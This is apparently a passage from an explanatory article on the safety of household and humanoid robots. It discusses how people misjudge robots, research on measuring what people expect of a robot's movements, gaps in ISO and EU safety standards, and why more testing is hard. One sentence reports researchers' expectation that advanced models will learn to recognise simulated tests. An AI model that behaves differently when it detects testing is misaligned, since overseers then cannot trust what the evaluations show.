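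Looking human could make this worse, because a friendly face or soft skin can lead people to expect abilities or gentleness that the robot doesn't have. Pagliarani and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people followed irreversible and privacy-sensitive requests from a visibly faulty home robot, although they rated it less reliable. Researchers should therefore record what people do as well as what they say, and keep watching after the first session, because people may become careless after many uneventful handovers.

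In the proposal, one way to find out what people expect is to have them demonstrate the movement they would choose, then measure how well the robot's movement fits. A human-like reach could score well, but only on predictability, and people's corrections could show that they want a robot to move differently.

The proposal is useful because it keeps a good score in one area from hiding a bad one in another. But it is a research agenda, and Pagliarani and colleagues haven't yet tested the whole framework in an experiment. Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable and how accurate expectations need to be.

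### Do the standards leave gaps?

Alt and colleagues argue that existing safety standards cover only immediate harm on impact. They also say most jobs involving contact require safety fences or similar equipment, which prevents people and robots from working closely together. They are launching a research organisation for physical AI safety, so they have a stake in these claims.

Their claim doesn't hold for all the rules. The European Union's Machinery Regulation also covers fire, extreme temperatures, falling objects and foreseeable misuse, and ISO's rules include force limiting for work where people and robots aren't fully separated. But a force limit doesn't prevent a robot from handing a knife to a toddler, and a general duty to assess risks doesn't specify how to prove that a learned controller will never do so.

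More testing won't easily fill this gap. Alt and colleagues expect advanced models to learn to recognise simulated tests, while many dangerous situations would be unethical to stage with real people. Fixing a problem after release may also be slow. A company that discovers a dangerous fault in 10,000 household robots has to visit the homes or keep the robots permanently connected to a network, and that connection could give attackers a way in.

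Standards bodies don't seem to have replied directly to these arguments, but they have acknowledged some gaps in their standards. According to the proposal for ISO 25785-1 on the website of BSI, the British standards body, existing industrial standards don't address the hazards of robots that must actively balance. In *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards*, a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE, Prather (2025) argues that humanoids bring new risks and that standards must evolve. In *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety*, Carole Franklin of the industry association A3 calls it "essential that safety standards keep up with the latest advancements". The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report, and a household robot's software could change many times in that time.
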